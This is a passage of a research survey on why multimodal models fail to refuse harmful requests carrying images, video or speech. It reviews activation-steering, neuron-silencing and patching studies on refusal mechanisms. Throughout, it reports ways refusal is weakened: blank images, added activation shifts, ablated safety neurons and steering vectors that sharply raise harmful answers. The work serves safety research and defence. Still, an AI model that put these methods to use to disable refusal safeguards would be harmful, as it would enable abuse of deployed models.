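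Zou and colleagues also measured the average change in activation from the text version to the image version, and compared it with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Part of this difference is expected from sorting requests by outcome, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that a shift towards "safe" causes the failure to refuse. The unsafe text requests included many that the models refuse, so the direction from unsafe to safe also runs from refusing to answering. Requests that the model answered would tend to lie further along it for that reason alone.

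### What a blank image changes

An image can also move activations somewhere unfamiliar without making them look any safer. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, argue that images move activations out of the region where the backbone learned to refuse. They used 1,110 harmful typed requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. The table shows how often three models gave unsafe responses.

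| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request only | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |
| Request and caption | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Request and original picture | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Request and picture with added noise | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |
| Request and blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |

A blank image weakened refusal nearly as much as a real picture in the two smaller models, and more than a real picture in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The captions had very little effect. Something about image input therefore weakened refusal in these models, whatever the picture showed. In a plot of the last token's activations, inputs with and without an image formed separate clusters. Adding an image therefore changed the activations a lot, but the plot alone doesn't connect that change to harm.

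They also tried to reverse it. Let $\mathbf{h}_o$ be the activation with the original picture, $\mathbf{h}_c$ the activation with a blank or noisy one, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ the activation for the typed request alone. The corrected activation is

$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \mathbf{h}_o + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a separate correction for each request, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original pictures fell from 61.53% to 3.15%. But at full strength, the right-hand side equals $\mathbf{h}_t + (\mathbf{h}_o - \mathbf{h}_c)$. It puts back the activation of the typed request, which the model already refuses, so this result shows little about what went wrong.

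A second version used one direction for the whole dataset, and the unsafe rate still fell to 5.41%. This is better evidence that a general effect of image input was blocking refusal, because the direction isn't tailored to each request. The result may not carry over to other data. When Wei and colleagues applied the per-request version to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the HADES benchmark, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 84.9% to 74.5% for the images that most often produced them.

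These experiments don't show that the model missed the harm, since the typed request stated it throughout. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. The study also kept the harmful wording, and adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 15% to 34%. On a two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless queries were largely separate without the image but overlapped with it. Some evidence for missed harm therefore comes from requests that state the harm in text. But the plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, and adding an image creates a lot of new variation, which can hide a distinction that still exists in other directions.

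### Telling answered requests apart from harmless ones

Wei and colleagues also kept the harm explicit in the text, so that vaguer wording or a misread picture couldn't explain why a model failed to refuse. They gave 7,290 harmful requests with images, and 3,000 harmless ones for comparison, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. They sorted the harmful requests by whether the model refused or answered, and examined the activations at the last token.

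The models seem to have recognised the harm in the harmful requests they answered, because those requests looked different from harmless ones inside the models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction with the most variation separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the direction with the second most separated refused harmful requests from answered ones. Probes could tell all three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of every model.

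The separation between refused and answered requests is unsurprising, because Wei and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word. Two responses with different first words must come from different activations at the last token, at least by the final layer. Finding a difference after sorting requests by outcome shows where the decision can be read, but not why the model made it.

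The separation between harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones is more relevant, because the model answered both. But the harmless requests came from LLaVA-Instruct, a general training set, and the harmful ones from two safety benchmarks. These sets differ in topic, phrasing and type of picture, so a probe could score almost perfectly by recognising which dataset a request came from. A stricter test would use harmless requests with wording and images similar to those of the harmful ones.

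Wei and colleagues also found that many harmful answers contained warnings. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave instructions for hacking into a device and ended by saying that hacking is illegal. It's hard to see how a model could write such a warning without some representation of the harm.

Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often returned after a text model had started to comply, so a warning at the end of an answer may be a response to what the model has just written rather than a sign that it recognised the harm beforehand. The count of warnings is also too high, because the phrases used to find them included "please note that" and "it is important to note". Measuring the harm signal before the first word of the answer would avoid both problems.

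### Measuring the shift from refusing to answering

To measure what an image does to a request, Wei and colleagues subtract the last token's activation without the image from its activation with the image:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}(\text{image},\text{text}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{text}).$$

This total shift includes everything the image adds, such as its objects and colours. To isolate the part related to refusal, they compute a unit vector $\mathbf{d}$ that points from the average refused harmful request to the average answered one. The projection onto it is $s = \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, and dividing by the length of the total shift gives the normalised shift:

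$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf{h}\rVert}.$$

Suppose a typed request has the activation (0,2), adding an image changes it to (3,6), and $\mathbf{d}$ is (1,0). The total shift is (3,4), which has length 5. Its projection onto $\mathbf{d}$ is 3, so the normalised shift is 3/5, or 0.6. The other component, 4, could represent what the picture shows. The normalised shift would be 1 if the image moved the activation straight towards answering, and 0 if it moved the activation perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$.

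Normalised shifts were usually above 0.3 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. This is evidence that an image doesn't move every input towards answering by the same amount, because harmless requests with images would then show the same shift.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift also depended on the picture. HADES has five generated pictures for each harmful request, so Wei and colleagues could keep the text the same and rank the pictures by how well they matched it. Closer matches led to larger shifts and more harmful answers, so the picture's content has an effect beyond that of a blank image. Simply failing to see harm in pictures would not obviously explain why more relevant pictures made refusal less likely.

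Wei and colleagues then removed part or all of the shift along $\mathbf{d}$ in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers in each case.

| Component removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half of the shift along $\mathbf{d}$ | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| 80% of it | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All of it | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

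They also added a typical shift to harmful requests that the model had refused. The model then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the strength of the shift, compared with at most 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

These results are strong evidence about what controls refusal in this model, but weaker evidence that it recognised the harm, because a direction from refused to answered requests may be little more than the refusal direction reversed. In the example with one harm and one refusal coordinate, adding 3 to the refusal coordinate would make the model refuse at both (1,0) and (4,0). The intervention would therefore work whether the model had missed the harm or had recognised it and failed to refuse.

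The same intervention was less effective in LLaVA-1.5-7B when only the image conveyed the harm. On that version of HADES, harmful answers fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. Perhaps the model did not recognise the harm in many of these images, so removing a shift towards answering was not enough to make it refuse. But in ShareGPT4V and InternVL, harmful answers to the same kind of input fell below 10%, so this explanation may apply only to some models.

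### Falling short of the refusal boundary

If images damaged the refusal mechanism, pushing activations along the refusal direction should no longer cause refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this while developing MMALIGNER. In each of four models, they computed a direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ from typed requests, as the difference between the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and those for safe requests, using the layer where the two groups were least similar.

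They then took 50 safe requests with images and shifted the activations by the same amount in each of three directions. The table shows how often each model refused afterwards.

| Direction of the push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Perpendicular | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

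The model can therefore still refuse when the input includes an image, as long as the signal is strong enough. To measure how strong it has to be, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest push that made the model refuse each of 20 safe requests of each kind. They call the median of these pushes, $\tau$, the refusal boundary. The next table compares refusal rates for 972 harmful requests with the share that were past the boundary without any push.

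| Model | Typed, refused | Typed, past boundary | With image, refused | With image, past boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 31.89% | 0.62% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 31.79% | 4.01% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 91.56% | 49.79% | 42.59% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 88.99% | 49.28% | 51.85% |

The two measures agree fairly well, differing by at most 13 points. The 0.01% for LLaVA-NeXT must be an error, because one request out of 972 is 0.10%. Most harmful requests with images fell short of the boundary in three of the four models, and about half did in Llama 3.2 Vision.

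Zhang and colleagues describe this as requests crossing to the wrong side of a boundary learned from text. More precisely, the direction comes from text, but they measured the boundary separately for requests with images. In the method they built on this analysis, they measure a request's position from the average safe request with an image, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\delta = (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} - \tau.$$

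The request is past the boundary if $\delta$ is positive. Suppose safe requests with images average 1 along the direction, a harmful one is at 3, and reaching the boundary takes a push of 4 from that average. Then $\delta = (3-1)-4 = -2$, and the model answers. If images moved every request down by 5, the safe average would be −4 and the harmful request would be at −2, so $\delta$ would still be −2.

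This measure cancels out any shift shared by all image inputs, so the harmful requests fell short because they were closer to the safe ones than in text. This fits the weak image probe of Zou and colleagues.

The push experiment shows that the later layers can still turn a strong enough signal into a refusal when an image is present, but it does not settle whether the models missed the harm. The direction comes from harmful requests that the models refused, so it mixes harm with refusal, and the gap along it could shrink because either signal had weakened. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the answers still addressed the harmful request, but a model can understand what a request asks for without representing it as harmful.

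### When only a video shows the harm

The best evidence that models can recognise harm without harmful wording comes from video. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open video models on harmful videos with two kinds of typed question. When the question was openly harmful, the models refused 53.05% of the time on average and gave harmful answers 35.84% of the time. When the question was harmless in itself but related to the video, refusals fell to 14.22% and harmful answers rose to 48.33%.

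The researchers checked whether the models had understood the videos by asking them to label four attributes of each video and write a summary. They also computed a refusal direction from other datasets and measured how far each kind of input lay along it. The scores in the last three columns can't be compared between models because each model has its own scale.

| Model | Correct labels | Harmful answers, harmless question with video | Score, harmless text | Score, harmful text | Score, harmless text with harmful video |
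|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.8% | 59.1% | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.3% | 42.7% | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 95.0% | 36.1% | 18.17 | 30.88 | 20.70 |
| InternVL3.5 | 95.5% | 49.1% | −19.29 | 3.69 | −0.16 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 88.5% | 47.8% | −8.13 | 41.97 | 10.79 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 81.1% | 55.2% | 4.16 | 23.94 | 9.72 |

Models that labelled the videos more accurately did not give fewer harmful answers. InternVL3.5 labelled them most accurately but still gave harmful answers to almost half of these inputs. Poor understanding of the videos therefore can't explain most of the failures.

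In every model, a harmful video with a harmless question produced a lower refusal score than harmful text did. Compared with harmless text alone, adding the video raised the score in four models and lowered it in the two Qwen models. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, the score rose by 18.92 with a harmful video and by 50.10 with harmful text, so the video had about 38% of the text's effect. The figure was 20% for InternVideo2.5, 28% for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 83% for InternVL3.5. The comparison included no harmless videos, so some of these changes could come from adding any video at all.

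*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports a 2026 analysis of Qwen3-VL-32B in which harmful text activated the refusal direction most strongly and harmful images activated it only moderately.

The video models could recognise much of the content when asked about it, but they may not have represented it as harmful while answering a different question. Like people, models may pay attention to different things in a video depending on what they are asked. Telling the models to reason about harmful elements of the video before deciding reduced harmful answers from 48.33% to 0.80%. The information was therefore available to them, but the instruction could have worked by making them notice the harm or by making them act on harm they had already recognised.

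### Why one model can support both hypotheses

Zou and colleagues could barely detect harm in LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for image requests, whereas Wei and colleagues detected it almost perfectly in the same model. The most likely reason is that Wei and colleagues left the harm in the typed text, so a probe could detect it from the words alone. When the harm depends on the image, a probe can detect it only if the model has worked it out. Differences between Wei and colleagues' harmful and harmless datasets probably raised their score too.

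The two results are therefore compatible. LLaVA-1.5-7B may represent the harm in an explicitly worded request but fail to refuse because the image weakens the refusal signal, and it may often miss the harm when the wording is harmless. The studies' findings conflict more directly on whether an image also weakens the harm signal when the wording is explicit, as the overlapping clusters in *VLM-GUARD* suggest it does. They also conflict on how much harm models recognise when only the picture or video shows it.

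Better probes alone won't settle whether models miss the harm or recognise it and fail to refuse. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found directions that detected harm from combinations of image and text almost perfectly but did not control refusal. A failed probe doesn't prove that the model missed the harm either, because the information could be at another position.

Another limitation is that most of these studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Wei and colleagues also tested newer models on explicitly harmful HADES requests with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 84.9% of these requests, compared with 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. So the clearest cases of recognising harm and failing to refuse are becoming rare, at least in Qwen models.

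Refusal remains much less reliable when the harm is only in the picture, as the wide range of refusal rates in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* showed. For current models, whether they miss the harm in a picture is probably a more important question than whether they recognise it and fail to refuse, but the causal evidence on it is weaker.

### A patching experiment to separate them

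The hypotheses predict different results if researchers exchange the harm signal between two versions of a request. Researchers would start with requests that a model refuses when typed and answers when an image conveys the harm. They would also need a harm direction that isn't just the refusal direction. They could get one by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, as Zhao and colleagues did for text. They would then exchange only the component along this direction, in layers before the refusal signal forms.

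| Patch | If the model missed the harm | If it recognised the harm but failed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm value from the typed run into the image run | The model starts to refuse | Little changes |
| Harm value from the image run into the typed run | The model stops refusing | The model still refuses |

In the earlier example, the typed request had a harm value of 4. If the image version has a value of 1, replacing it with 4 should restore refusal, provided that the later layers respond to harm as they do in text. If the image version already has a value of 4, the replacement changes nothing.

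The second patch puts the image run's harm value into a run where the model is known to refuse. If the model still refuses, that value was high enough for refusal, and something else went wrong in the image run. If neither patch changes anything, the direction may not affect refusal in that model, so the researchers would first need to show that removing the harm component from typed requests reduces refusal.

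Xu and colleagues added caption activations to image positions, which resembles the first patch but transfers everything in the caption, not just the harm signal. The MMALIGNER experiments pushed activations towards refusal, which bypasses the harm signal. None of the studies of this dispute tried both patches.

The typed and image versions contain different tokens, so researchers would have to patch at positions both share, such as the template markers after the request. The two versions should also end with the same words, given what Chang and colleagues found about harm directions and sentence endings. Patching along random directions would show whether the disturbance itself changes the answer. Pairing the same typed question with harmless pictures would show how much of the change comes from just having an image.

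The experiment could also reveal a failure between the two that the hypotheses describe. A model might represent the harm strongly at the image's positions but only weakly at the template markers, because attention didn't carry the information forward. The first patch would then restore refusal, just as it would if the model had missed the harm. To detect this failure, researchers would also have to measure how strongly the model represents harm at the image positions and patch what the attention layers add at the markers.

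## Do images and speech use the same internal refusal machinery as text?

Both hypotheses about lost refusals assume that a model refuses an image only if the image activates the mechanism that safety training built, mostly with text. When a model refuses a harmful picture or recording, it seems to use much of that mechanism. Silencing neurons found with typed requests makes most vision-language models refuse fewer harmful pictures, and in at least one speech model a refusal direction computed from text works almost as well on speech. Text and other inputs differ mostly in how the model processes them before it decides whether to refuse.

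### Searching for safety neurons

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searches ten vision-language models for the neurons behind refusal, first with typed requests and then with pictures. It defines a neuron as a single channel in an attention layer's output or at one stage of an MLP, which gives about a million candidates per model.

The researchers first used probes to narrow down the neurons. They kept only harmful inputs that the model refused and harmless inputs that it answered, then scored each neuron by how differently it activated on the two groups at the last token of the input. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the researchers ran a causal test on the 500 highest-ranked.

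In that test, they replaced a neuron's value with its average on harmless inputs and measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would open with a refusal. They averaged the drop over 250 harmful inputs. Changing any neuron can shift the output a little, so they did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, and computed

$$Z_n = \frac{\Delta P_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

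where $\Delta P_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls. If control neurons lower the probability by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a neuron that lowers it by 1.1 points scores 5. The researchers confirmed a neuron if its score was still significant after correcting for the number of candidates tested.

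The three rounds of searching found backup neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first, second and third rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 text neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, so a single search would have missed many of the neurons.

The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The visual search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each paired with VISAFE-EVAL's neutral question about the activity shown.

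### What happens when the neurons are silenced

The text search found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, or less than 0.01% of all neurons on average. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset.

The visual search found between 0 and 9 neurons. Silencing them lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection. On pictures from other sources, refusal changed by at most 6.3 points, and in some models it rose. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing one neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on the held-out pictures and by 0 points on those from other sources. The visual neurons probably respond to features of the collection used to find them, since 82.5% of its harmful pictures came from one dataset.

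The researchers then silenced each set of neurons while the models responded to new harmful pictures paired with the neutral question. This tests most directly whether the models rely on the text mechanism to refuse pictures. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Change, text neurons silenced | Change, visual neurons silenced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
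| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | −26.4 | none found |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | +0.2 | none found |

Silencing the text neurons made nine of the ten models refuse harmful pictures less often. The refusal rate fell by about 20 points on average across all ten. The exception, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, already refused few harmful pictures. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy on a test of visual understanding changed by at most 1.1 points in the five models the researchers checked. Some of the neurons that make the models refuse typed requests therefore also help make them refuse pictures.

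They are only part of the mechanism, because Gemma-4-31B still refused 62.7% of the harmful pictures without them. The models also still refused many harmful typed questions. Refusal of these fell by an average of 43 points, but by only 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B. That model lost four times as many refusals of pictures as of typed questions, perhaps because pictures produce a weaker refusal signal that is easier to push below the threshold for refusing.

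In some models, the neurons may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. On one set of typed requests, silencing them in Qwen3.5-9B cut refusals by 30.5 points when measured by phrase matching, but by only 7.5 points when measured by GPT-4o. The model often still declined, but without the usual phrases. The table uses GPT-4o's measurements, so a change in wording alone should not count as a lost refusal.

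### Why a search can miss a working mechanism

Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the visual search, so something in the model must produce those refusals, but the search confirmed no neurons. The search also confirmed no neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that result is less informative because the model refused only 5.7% of its pictures, so there were few refusals to explain.

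A search that tests neurons one at a time can miss a mechanism spread across many neurons with small effects. Suppose control neurons change the probability of refusal by an average of zero percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If 20 neurons each add 1 point, each is 5 standard deviations above the control average, and the search finds them all. If the same 20-point total comes from 1,000 neurons that each add 0.02 points, each is only 0.1 standard deviations above the average, and the search finds none.

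On image inputs, the text neurons probably matter as a group, while each has too small an effect to pass the visual search's test. Silencing them together made most models refuse fewer harmful pictures, so the visual search might have been expected to find many of them again, but it confirmed no more than nine neurons in any model. The two experiments used different pictures but addressed the same question.

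The search could also have discarded relevant neurons before testing them, since only 500 candidates per round reached the causal test. It read activations only at the last token, so it could not find neurons that detect harm at the image's token positions. The researchers did not examine image encoders, connectors or attention patterns. They write that "diffuse" means not concentrated in a few neurons, rather than absent.

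Refusals of pictures may also have more varied causes. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that can't be answered from the picture. Telling three models to refuse when the picture lacked evidence raised refusal by 19 to 45 points, while telling them to refuse harmful requests changed it by between −2 and +13 points. A model can therefore decline a question about a picture for reasons unrelated to harm. If some refusals in the visual search had such causes, the neurons behind safety refusals would be harder to pick out. That search used pictures filtered to fit the question, which should have limited the problem.

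### Five directions or fifty?

The same study also compares how many directions refusal depends on for text and for images. The researchers computed the directions that best separate harmful from harmless activations, removed the top $k$ at one layer, and counted refusals by phrase matching. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate in percentage points. The last column is the visual effect minus the random effect.

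| Directions removed | Text | Visual | Random, visual inputs | Visual beyond random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The researchers conclude that text safety is concentrated in about 5 directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. The results for this model support that conclusion less than they appear to.

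With text, removing five directions lowers refusal by only 5 to 7 points, and removing more adds little, so most refusals remain. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in other models by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer. The evidence that a few directions account for most of the effect is clearer in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing 50 lowered it by 52.

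With pictures, removing just one direction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 30 points. Removing more directions lowered it further, but so did removing more random ones, and the difference between the two effects stayed between 22 and 28 points. After subtracting this general disruption, removing one visual direction therefore lowers refusal about as much as removing 50.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the visual effect grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 points with fifty. It grew from 4 to 19 in the 8B version and from 13 to 22 in the 32B version. These models are better evidence that visual refusal is spread over many directions, but the study reports no random control for them. The researchers also can't tell whether the extra directions are specific to safety or reflect how varied pictures are.

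### Text refusal directions applied to images

If pictures use the text mechanism, a refusal direction computed from typed requests should have some effect on them. D'Incà and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B by steering the models while they captioned safe and unsafe pictures. They did not add a fixed vector. Instead, they amplified whatever component the activation $\mathbf{h}$ already had along the unit refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$:

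$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the component, which moves a positive component further towards refusal and a negative one further towards answering. This works only if unsafe pictures have positive components and safe pictures do not.

Steering at most layers made the models refuse more unsafe pictures than safe ones. The text direction therefore separates unsafe pictures from safe ones to some extent, even though it was computed without any pictures. But the models also refused many safe pictures, and steering at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of them.

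To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues defined a separation score for each layer:

$$\text{Sep} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unsafe}} \cos(\mathbf{h}, \hat{\mathbf{d}}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}} \cos(\mathbf{h}, \hat{\mathbf{d}}).$$

The score is high when unsafe pictures align with the refusal direction and safe ones do not. It was close to zero in all three models. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe pictures aligned with the refusal direction, so steering pushed both towards refusal.

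The researchers then estimated what all images have in common by averaging each model's activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. They subtracted this average from the activations for real pictures. The separation score rose across layers in all three models. In a plot for Gemma 3, unsafe pictures now lay towards the refused typed requests and safe pictures towards the accepted ones.

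In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1,0), a safe picture is at (5,2), an unsafe picture is at (6,2), and the neutral average is (5.4,0). The pictures' cosine similarities with the refusal direction are 0.93 and 0.95, so the separation score is only 0.02. Subtracting the neutral average moves the pictures to (−0.4,2) and (0.6,2), which changes the similarities to −0.20 and 0.29 and raises the separation score to 0.48.

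The two pictures differ by 1 along the refusal direction both before and after the subtraction, because subtracting the same vector from both can't change their difference. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model now has more information about harm. The subtraction moves the zero point to between the two pictures, and the steering formula depends on where zero is. In Molmo2-8B, a steering defence built on this idea made the model refuse 68.1% of unsafe pictures and 7.3% of safe ones. Without the subtraction, the model refused 97.1% of unsafe pictures and 99.2% of safe ones.

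These experiments show that steering a model with a text direction can make it refuse pictures selectively, but they don't show that the model relies on this direction without steering. Suresh and colleagues state the same limit for a direction they computed from questions about pictures that a model had answered or refused.

### A shift shared by all images

The alignment of images with refusal need not contradict the earlier findings that images move activations towards "safe" or towards answering. Zou and colleagues measured how far an activation moves when an image replaces its caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where image activations lie relative to zero.

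Suppose a harmless typed request scores 1 along the refusal direction and a harmful one scores 8, while with images the scores are 5 and 6. Both image requests are well above zero, so amplifying their components along this direction pushes both towards refusal, even though images moved the harmful request towards "safe". The gap between harmful and harmless has shrunk from 7 to 1, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart. If images had moved both requests by the same amount, the gap would still be 7. A threshold set for text might then give too many or too few refusals, but the model would still have the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

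The studies also used different models and tasks, so the example shows only that their results are compatible. No study has measured all four positions in the same model.

There is good evidence that benign and attack pictures cause a large shared shift in a model's activations. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) added either a benign picture or one from a set of attacks to harmful typed requests that five models refused. They measured the change in activations at three layers per model. In all 15 layers, the average shifts for benign and attack pictures pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99. They conclude that the direction of the shift mainly marks the presence of an image. In the layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they studied most closely, attack pictures caused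 larger shifts than benign ones, and the shifts differed more in size than in direction.

In the same layer, subtracting the shift for benign pictures raised refusal of requests with attack pictures from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. The shared shift therefore suppresses refusal as well as marking that an image is present.

The size of this effect depends on how refusals are measured. These refusal rates count answers that open with standard refusal phrases. When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the responses instead, the average gain over the 15 cases fell from 41 points to 8. The judge had already counted 81% to 95% of the original responses as refusals, including evasive answers without the usual phrases. The shift clearly suppresses the standard opening of a refusal, but it may have a much smaller effect on whether the model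 helps.

### Image tokens that become text-like too late

A harmful picture could also fail to trigger refusal because information about the harm takes the right form too late. Each attention layer runs once per token, so information that takes that form at layer 20 can't affect a component at layer 12 that relies on it.

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found this kind of delay in ordinary tasks. They gave three vision-language models matched questions about an image or an equivalent text, such as how many bananas are in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they identified a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The image and text circuits shared 18% of their components on average, after correction for chance.

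The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Swapping the parts that process the question or those that produce the answer barely changed performance, even though the two versions' parts had few components in common. Swapping the parts that process the image or text itself worked no better than using random components. Different neurons can therefore do the same job, which is another reason for caution when a search finds different safety neurons for text and pictures.

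The researchers compared each image token with the most similar token of the matching text at the same layer. Similarity rose through the network but became high only in later layers, after attention had already moved much of the content to the question and the answer position. To test whether this delay mattered, they recorded image tokens in a later layer and inserted them into an earlier one during a second run. This raised accuracy on image questions by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Doing the same with text tokens helped less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain may be overstated, because the researchers report results for the best pair of layers in each case.

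This is compatible with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image vectors entering the backbone already resemble text representations from its middle layers. An image vector can have a recognisable meaning from the start and still differ in form from the text vectors that the earliest layers usually process.

The delay that Nikankin and colleagues found could also affect refusal, though they did not study it. Suppose an attention head at layer 12 detects harm in text tokens and passes it to the decision token. If a picture of a bomb produces the same pattern only at layer 20, that head will miss it. A later head might still detect it, but the caption experiments of Xu, Pang and colleagues suggest that refusal depends mostly on a particular group of layers. A more direct test would move a harmful picture's later activations into earlier layers and check whether the model starts to refuse.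 Unlike adding a caption's activations, this would give the model no harmful text.

### One concept, two directions

Even with the right timing, the same concept can have a different direction in each input channel. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined CLIP and three similar models, which map whole images and whole captions into a shared space. They trained one sparse autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then matched features that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs.

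The matched image and text features often represented the same concept but usually pointed in different directions, even in the best-matched pairs. Their cosine similarity was 0.58 for baseball and 0.50 for policeman. This helps to explain modality split, an earlier finding that a single autoencoder trained on both images and text uses separate features for the same concept. Two features reconstruct the vectors more accurately than one shared feature would.

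If the directions representing harm in text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.58, tools built on the text direction would only partly work on images. An image signal of strength 10 would measure 5.8 along the text direction and could fall short of a detection threshold of 7. Removing the text direction would leave a signal of about 8.1. The text direction could then steer the model on image inputs but still be a poor detector of harm in them.

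This finding applies to chat models only by analogy, because the vectors come from encoders like those in many vision-language models, and no connector or backbone has processed them. Later layers could bring the directions closer together. Some of the difference may also come from the method, because separately trained autoencoders can learn slightly different directions for the same concept.

Some neurons in a chat model's backbone respond to both images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) recorded the MLP neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 image-text pairs. Some neurons were active mainly on image tokens, some mainly on text tokens, and some on both, including one that responded to pictures of doughnuts and to the word. The study observed activations without changing them and did not look at harm, so it shows that the two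 inputs share neurons for ordinary objects, but not that refusal uses those neurons.

### Speech in the refusal layers

Lin and colleagues argue that speech activations are unsuitable for controlling refusal. They presented their paired harmful and harmless questions to Qwen2-Audio as text and as synthetic speech and plotted the last token's activations in two dimensions. When the questions were typed, the harmful and harmless ones overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle layers, but when they were spoken, the two groups were separate from the early layers onward.

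The researchers then computed two steering vectors from spoken requests. Both made the model less safe, raising the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0% and 90.8%. A vector computed by adding a typed refusal phrase to the spoken requests worked better. The researchers conclude that speech leaves no shared region in which to steer, and that the refusal signal should come from text.

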